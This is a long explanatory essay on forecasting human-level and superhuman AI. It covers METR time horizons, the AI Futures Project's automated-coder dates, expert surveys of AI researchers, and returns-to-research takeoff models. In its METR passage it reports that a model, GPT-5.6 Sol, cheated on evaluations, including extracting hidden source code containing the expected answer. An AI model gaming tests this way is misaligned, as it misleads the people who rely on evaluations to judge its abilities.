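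In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists the horizons of successive models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, twice the horizon of the leading model two months earlier.

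That last measurement, for Opus 4.6, has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and the suite had too few hard ones. Only 5 of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable. Cotra adds that for long tasks, METR more often has to guess the human time instead of measuring it.

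The next models were even harder to measure. METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of these values reliable.

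### From 12 hours to a year

To get a date from the series, a forecaster needs a starting value, a doubling time and a threshold. A common threshold is a year of human work, or about 2,000 hours. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 is an increase by a factor of 167, or 7.4 doublings.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time of the time horizon since 2024 at 89 days. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Several forecasters use a doubling time of roughly four months. The table applies each rate from the release of Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, and also shows how the dates change if the target changes.

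| Human time for the task | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work month (167 hours) | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 |
| One work year (2,000 hours) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Three work years (6,000 hours) | Spring 2028 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

The projected date is less sensitive to the starting value than to the growth rate, which applies to every doubling. With a four-month doubling time, any starting value in METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 gives a work-year date between autumn 2027 and the end of 2028.

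The rate depends mainly on which years forecasters include. The faster rates rest on fewer models and on the part of the scale that METR measures worst, while the slow rate gives a lot of weight to models from before developers trained AI to reason at length. Cotra's experience supports the faster rates. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had more than doubled the previous figure of about five hours in two and a half months, and she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

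By late November 2026, the three rates imply time horizons of about 31, 62 and 113 hours. All three are well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers its measurements unreliable, so the old task suite couldn't settle the question.

The 2,000-hour threshold is the most arbitrary part. Somebody who spends a year on a project learns along the way, changes the plan and deals with other people, and nobody knows whether an AI that finishes such a project half the time could replace a whole team. On the other hand, the trend might steepen, because an AI that can handle a one-year project may need few new skills to handle a two-year one, so each doubling could be easier than the last.

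*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, instead estimates when AI will succeed at 80% of tasks that take a person a month. Its author thought automation might start to speed up AI research substantially at that point. If the horizon doubles every 170 days, AI would reach this milestone in four years, in 2029, though the author has little confidence in extending the trend that far. The match with Kurzweil's date is a coincidence, because Redwood chose its milestone for reasons unrelated to passing a Turing test.

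### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's original tasks are well defined and self-contained, and it is easy to check whether a model has completed them. But Lee points out that often in real work, people have to figure out what needs doing, the goal changes partway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

The horizon therefore depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon for software tasks that are especially easy and cheap to check is about 20 times longer than METR's. The author had expected a factor of only about four. For tasks picked at random inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than METR's. If horizons double every four months, growing by a factor of 20 takes about seventeen months and growing by a factor of three takes about six, so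 AI could reach the same horizon on the two kinds of task almost two years apart.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents succeed at its own research work. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. In October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

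In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data like these to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart, and the *AI 2027* scenario, greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He says the gap between the projections and actual performance is growing. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than either projection implied.

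As a rough check, we can fit METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages, treating each task as if it were at the middle of its range. On this fit, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October. That is well below METR's figures for 2026, so Naam is right about the level. But the horizon doubled every five months, which is close to the trend he criticizes. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, though estimating it requires extending the curve well beyond the data.

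Both results could be true if the agents are getting better at hard tasks while still making careless mistakes on easy ones. In that case, choosing a 50% or an 80% threshold would change the growth rate as well as the starting value. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months from its October level, it would reach a work year in late 2030, but the 80% horizon would give no useful date. Four percentages are very weak evidence for either trend, and researchers may also have started giving their agents harder problems as the agents improved.

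*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a new measurement that METR released in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

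One reason is probably that developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Extrapolating from checkable tasks can therefore give a fairly good date for other checkable tasks but a poor one for human-level AI in general.

### The AI Futures Project's automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to turn these trends into explicit dates. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over coding completely and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that this timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, while the timelines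 model he had helped build gave December 2028.

The group's later forecasts start with what it calls an automated coder. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An automated coder could write all of a company's software and still fall short of human-level AI, because it might choose research projects badly or be unable to teach a class, negotiate a contract or pass a Turing test. The group calls systems that are at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task "top-expert-dominating AI".

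In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time to four and four and a half months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, this lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, even with no improvement in AI.

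By August, the AI Futures Project was calling its reliance on horizons a huge weakness. It was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about how sharply the trend should steepen. The group added two other ways to date the milestone and gave each a weight in the final forecast.

Its preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

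The present uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 gives autumn 2027.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess how much a company would earn when it had just built an automated coder. Revenue is a sign that customers find AI useful, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

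All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the same few people chose the inputs to all three methods, and the group admits it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's output when he set his uplift parameters. The forecasters also adjusted the output by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too high and lowered it to 60%.

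The group also forecasts by checking how closely events have followed its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the advance from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, which would mean an automated coder arrives in mid-2027.

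A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and the building of data centres. By the group's own estimate, uplift was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then. Apparently one of the forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The group also says the uplift score looks so low partly because it now thinks AI was helping less at the start of the scenario than it had assumed. The critic's objection still holds, because the group itself considers uplift the most informative measure.

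### The move to 2027

In November 2026, the group shifted its dates sharply again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave chances of 35% to 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

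Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

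| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending AI's skill at choosing research, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
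| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

February 2027, the earliest date in the table, is also the least convincing. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November. To get the February date, the forecasters kept only the unusual runs that matched METR's result. If a model gives such a low chance to something that then happens, it may be wrong in ways that also affect the remaining runs. The forecasters know this and spent part of the update looking for the mistake, but they reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the model's date moved later.

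The evidence for the speed-up is also hard for outsiders to examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and it wouldn't have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. The forecasters published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

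In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI down. He also worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility.

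His lower figure seems more sensible given how far the group's dates have moved. Kokotajlo's median was around 2027 when he began the scenario, late 2029 by the start of 2026, and mid-2028 in April. By November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. He and his colleagues deserve credit for publishing each revision with its reasons. But if new evidence can move a forecast by more than a year within a few months, later evidence may well do the same, in either direction.

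The dates are also conditional, which headlines tend to omit. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or a deliberate slowdown. The forecasters want companies to pause or slow frontier development. If companies did so, an automated coder could arrive years after the published date, and the delay would not show that the forecast was wrong.

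## What dates do surveys of experts give, and how are they calculated?

Surveys of experts give later dates than trend-based forecasts. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2042. An expert panel surveyed in 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for human-level AI under another demanding definition. Individual answers vary widely, and a small change in the question can move the result by decades.

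### How a survey median is made

Since 2016, AI Impacts, which also reconstructed Kurzweil's argument for 2045, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The surveys' main milestone is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, respondents had to consider whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore jobs like serving on a jury, where being human is itself an advantage.

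Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and say how many years it will take to reach each one. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and give a probability for each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. They then average the probabilities from all the curves for each year, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

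For a small example, take three people who answer in 2024 and whose own 50% dates are 2029, 2044 and 2104. Suppose each person's curve is:

p = 1 − 0.5^(t/m)

Here t is the number of years after 2024, and m is the number of years until that person's 50% date. This is one of the simplest curves in the gamma family, which AI Impacts uses. For the second person m is 20, so the chance is 50% after 20 years and 75% after 40.

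| Respondent | By 2029 | By 2041 | By 2044 | By 2104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 91% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| Second | 16% | 45% | 50% | 94% |
| Third | 4% | 14% | 16% | 50% |
| Average | 23% | 50% | 53% | 81% |

The combined forecast is 2041. The median of the three dates is 2044 and their average is 2059. If the third person changed their answer to "never", the combined curve would still reach 50% in about 2047.

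Most of the 23% chance by 2029 comes from the first person. Something similar happens in the real surveys. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the probability of HLMI within ten years, the mean answer was 18% but the median was 10%. A combined forecast can give a fairly high chance of early arrival because a minority is very confident of it, even if the typical respondent isn't.

Adamczewski criticizes the curve fitting because a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he redid the analysis with curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

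### The surveys from 1972 to 2024

Expert surveys are older than Kurzweil's forecasts, and *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes several early ones. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and their most common answer was that human-level machine intelligence was more than fifty years away.

At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, the organizers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. The audience included all the living participants of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and 41% said it would never happen. Only nine (7%) expected it within 25 years, so Kurzweil's 2029 was a very unusual date when he repeated it in 2005.

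Enthusiasts gave earlier dates, though still later than 2029. Among 21 people surveyed at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, the 50% date was 2040 for an AI passing the Turing test and 2045 for an AI doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people and got 170 responses, a rate of 31%. They asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

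These are medians of the respondents' dates, with no curve fitting. A few people chose very distant years (the form allowed anything up to 5000), which raised the mean for the 50% date to 2081. Müller and Bostrom left out the people who ticked "never" (4% of respondents for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date).

Both surveys call their milestone HLMI, but AI Impacts' version is much harder to reach. It requires machines to do every task, not just most professions, better and more cheaply than people.

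For its first survey, AI Impacts and its collaborators contacted everyone who published at two major machine learning conferences in 2015. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers replied. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the combined forecasts from all four surveys.

| Survey | People who answered | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
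|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31% of those invited) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |

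For the 2022 survey, Portfolio gives 2059 and the paper on the 2023 survey gives 2060. Not all the respondents counted in the table answered the HLMI question; in 2023, for example, 1,714 did.

The combined forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which probably explains much of the change. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted. In 2023 it gave 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2031, so the chance by 2029 was between 10% and 20%.

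The researchers surveyed in late 2024 had seen far less AI progress than the forecasters who now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In the fourteen months after the survey, METR's time horizons rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio, so they were 21 months old when they appeared. They are a good record of what researchers thought at the end of 2024, but a new survey might well give an earlier date.

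The dates experts give can also move later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019, whose combined forecast was 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every task people can do now. The researchers resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents. This group's combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the shift could have been due to chance.

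### How the wording changes the date

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about the full automation of labour, which it defines as the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI.

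Respondents expected full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In the 2023 survey, the combined forecasts were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, a gap of 69 years. In the December 2024 survey, they were 2042 and 2098, a gap of 56 years. Portfolio says AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large.

Other differences between the two sets of questions may explain part of the gap. Before answering about full automation, people estimate dates for several occupations, which may remind them how varied and awkward real jobs are. The HLMI question also includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, while the full automation question doesn't. Neither difference seems nearly big enough to justify a gap of half a century.

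Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the result. The table gives the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting, as Adamczewski reports them.

| Milestone | When AI Impacts asked for a number of years | When AI Impacts asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% chance within 20 years, 50% within 40 |
| Full automation of labour | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% chance within 20 years, 10% within 50 |

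The typical 50% date for HLMI was 2043 in the half of the sample asked to name a year and 2063 in the half asked to give probabilities. AI Impacts' headline figure of 2047 averages over both halves. The gap may arise because people asked to name a year for a 50% chance start by imagining that the event will happen, while people asked for the probability for a particular year can easily give a low number. Adamczewski finds the same pattern in questions about individual occupations, such as retail sales, so it isn't limited to HLMI.

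Adamczewski thinks the questions about HLMI and full automation are similar enough to count as two wordings of one question. He pools the answers, giving each wording equal weight, and takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The pooled forecast deals with one real problem, which is that people who hear about the 2023 survey second-hand will usually hear the 2047 date for HLMI and not know that a very similar question, about full automation, gave 2116. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

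The year 2073 is a compromise between contradictory answers, and hardly anyone may believe it. Respondents also disagreed widely, with the middle half of the pooled forecasts for 2048 ranging from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. Adamczewski acknowledges that some would call expert opinion on this subject undefined or unstable. That seems right for the exact year, but the surveys can still show that many researchers take human-level AI by mid-century seriously.

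### Who answers the surveys

The result also depends on which experts the organizers invite and which of them reply. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The conference group was committed to building general AI and had the highest response rate, at 65%.

| Group in Müller and Bostrom's survey | Replies | Median 50% date |
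|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only the 29 most-cited authors counted as leading experts, and that building general intelligence was a specialized interest within AI. Without the enthusiasts, the result would have differed by about ten years. It would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of several groups combined has to lie between the lowest and highest of their separate medians.

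AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has published in certain conferences and journals. For the 2024 survey, it emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. About 90% of those invited did not reply, and they may have different views.

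The 2023 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, summarized in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), had a response rate of 15%. One reader of the summary argued that many researchers aren't very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently. The effect could be large. If the 10% who replied in 2024 gave an average chance of 50% by 2042 and everyone else would have said 30%, the average for the whole field would be 32%.

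AI Impacts' *FAQ* says misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is. In 2023 AI Impacts compared the response rates of different groups and found that most were similar. This suggests that most of those groups were fairly represented, but it can't show whether people who expect AI soon were more likely to respond than others in their group.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates too early. But AI Impacts thinks its surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less and less in the venues where it finds people to survey. That would make the dates too late.

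These missing researchers probably expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at frontier laboratories. Company researchers can see systems that outsiders can't, which is a reason to give their views extra weight, but their careers and often their finances depend on rapid progress. It's hard to say whether a perfectly representative survey would give a date earlier or later than 2042.

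### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The most recent large set of expert forecasts comes from a standing panel, so the same people can be surveyed again as AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in many fields.

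The institute first asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a date of 2047.

Headlines can easily omit the condition. Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because each median comes from a separate list of answers, and the same expert may not be in the middle of both.

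The institute's definition requires a commercially available AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The AI also can't cost more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A system could pass a Turing test and be very useful in most offices without coming close to meeting this definition. A footnote describes the milestone differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it isn't entirely clear which standard the panelists had in mind.

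They were also predicting one another's opinions. A panelist who expected experts to argue for years about whether a system qualified as AGI would give a later date than the one on which they thought AGI would arrive. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) records that the institute reported the answers to an earlier question of this kind as the probability of a scenario, when panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose that scenario. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed this out.

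The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that many members expect AI to improve more slowly than it has been. When the survey opened, the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

The median expert also gave 2030 as the year by which there was an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success, and the median superforecaster gave 2028. Going from three hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, which is about six months if the horizon doubles every four months and about ten if it doubles every seven. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but if they hadn't noticed how fast the horizon was growing, their date for AGI could be too late as well.

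### Metaculus and a poll from October 2026

Anyone can submit a forecast on the website Metaculus and update it at any time, so the site's medians change with the news much faster than the results of a survey that runs every year or two. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2020 the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, 33 years later than the 2029 consensus that Kurzweil cites for May 2022.

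A move of 33 years in about two years would be extraordinary, and the two figures may be for different questions, since Metaculus asks separately about weaker and stronger versions of general AI. Kurzweil can fairly say that many forecasters moved towards him, but a matching date for a weaker version doesn't show that they agree with him about human-level AI.

Researchers gave much earlier dates in a small poll the publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% of the 103 respondents said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or roughly 2029 to 2031.

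The poll's result agrees with Kurzweil better than those of the larger surveys do, and the researchers who answered it had seen the AI systems of 2026. But the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training, which is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task. The poll also had only 103 respondents, and about half of them thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. It is some evidence that opinion has changed since December 2024, but it can't show by how much.

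### Survey dates near 2049

Several of these medians are within two years of 2049, Gawdat's date for the singularity. The median is 2047 in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 2048 or 2050 in three of Müller and Bostrom's four groups, and 2047 and 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's two groups. Someone who saw only the years could take them as expert support for his forecast.

The survey dates are evidence against a singularity by 2049. They are all estimates of when AI will match or outperform people at work, which Gawdat expected by 2029. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, his 2029 forecast will have been about twenty years too early, and machines will have had no time to become a billion times smarter than people by 2049.

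None of these surveys asked about a billionfold lead. Müller and Bostrom came closest, by asking how soon after HLMI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median respondent gave a 75% chance within thirty years, while the most-cited authors gave 50%. That group's date for HLMI was 2050, so the thirty years would end in 2080.

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts how much AI will affect society, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10, the highest the institute describes, is comparable to the rise of humans. For 2040, the experts gave an average chance of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. A singularity like Gawdat's would surely belong at level 10, which these experts take seriously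 but consider fairly unlikely by 2040.

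## Why would sixteen or twenty years separate human-level from vastly superhuman AI?

If AI software kept improving at its recent pace, it would become a billion times more efficient in roughly sixteen to twenty years. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between his two dates and Gawdat leaves twenty, but neither derived his gap this way or estimated how quickly machines would improve themselves. Good and Vinge thought the machines would pull ahead very quickly. Estimates from newer models range from a couple of years to several centuries, mainly because nobody knows how much harder research gets as it advances.

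### The argument for a short gap

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. Vinge quotes a passage in which Good says that people would more likely than not build such a machine in the twentieth century.

Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. If each machine took ten years to design a successor that was 1% better, his premises would still be true, but the improvement would be too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky's later study of this problem, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" as an open question.

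Vinge wrote that animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be an equally radical break with the past, and would build still more intelligent successors in even less time.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He cited Kurzweil and Moravec for the soft takeoff but saw reasons to think a hard one plausible, even likely.

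He also expected software to be the difficult part, with human-level machines arriving only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If so, developers could immediately run the first human-level program very fast or in many copies, which makes a short gap more plausible. By Kurzweil's main estimate of the brain's computing power, developers have had hardware that powerful for years.

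### Why Kurzweil's second date is so late

Kurzweil also expects machines to improve themselves, but he calculated 2045 from the falling price of computing. His formula has no term for the arrival of human-level AI, although millions of such systems working as researchers would presumably speed up chip design.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff showed in 1985 how large that difference could be, using a model that the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. The model ignores physical limits and the growing difficulty of the work, but with the same starting assumptions as Kurzweil's, it gives a far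 shorter gap.

Kurzweil can reasonably defend his sixteen-year gap because his singularity is a merger of people with AI. Doctors would have to connect machines to human brains, and they can't do that as fast as software improves. He expects an AI that passes a Turing test to be superhuman in most fields already, so his timeline allows for vastly superhuman machines long before 2045. Gawdat can't use this defence because he dismisses the merger, and he gives no other reason for his twenty-year gap.

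### How returns to research set the pace

Researchers who study the gap now often model it with a number called r, the returns to research. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed amount of computing, and let E be all the research effort so far. The simplest version has two equations:

S = E^r and dE/dt = cS

The first equation describes how research turns into better software. The second is based on the assumption that AI does all the research and that doubling the software's efficiency doubles how much research the same chips can do. Ord describes this assumption in a 2026 model by AI takeoff researcher Tom Davidson and his colleagues, where AI labour equals the amount of computing multiplied by its efficiency.

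Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the previous one, but twice as much AI labour is available to supply it, so each doubling takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.8, for example, the next doubling requires 2.38 times as much effort from a workforce that has doubled, so it takes 19% longer. If r is 1.2, it requires 1.78 times as much effort, so it takes 11% less time.

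The table applies this to the thirty doublings of a billionfold gain, assuming that the first one takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the thirtieth doubling | Time for a billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 152 years | About 950 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 30 years |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 5 months | 19 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 13 days | 9 years |
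| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 40 minutes | 3.6 years |

Gawdat's twenty years would require r to be about 1.05, and Kurzweil's sixteen about 1.08. It would be quite a coincidence if r fell in that narrow range. The first doubling might also take much more or less than a year, which would change the totals in proportion. If millions of AI researchers completed it in a month, a billionfold gain would take two and a half years at an r of 1, and about 79 years at an r of 0.8.

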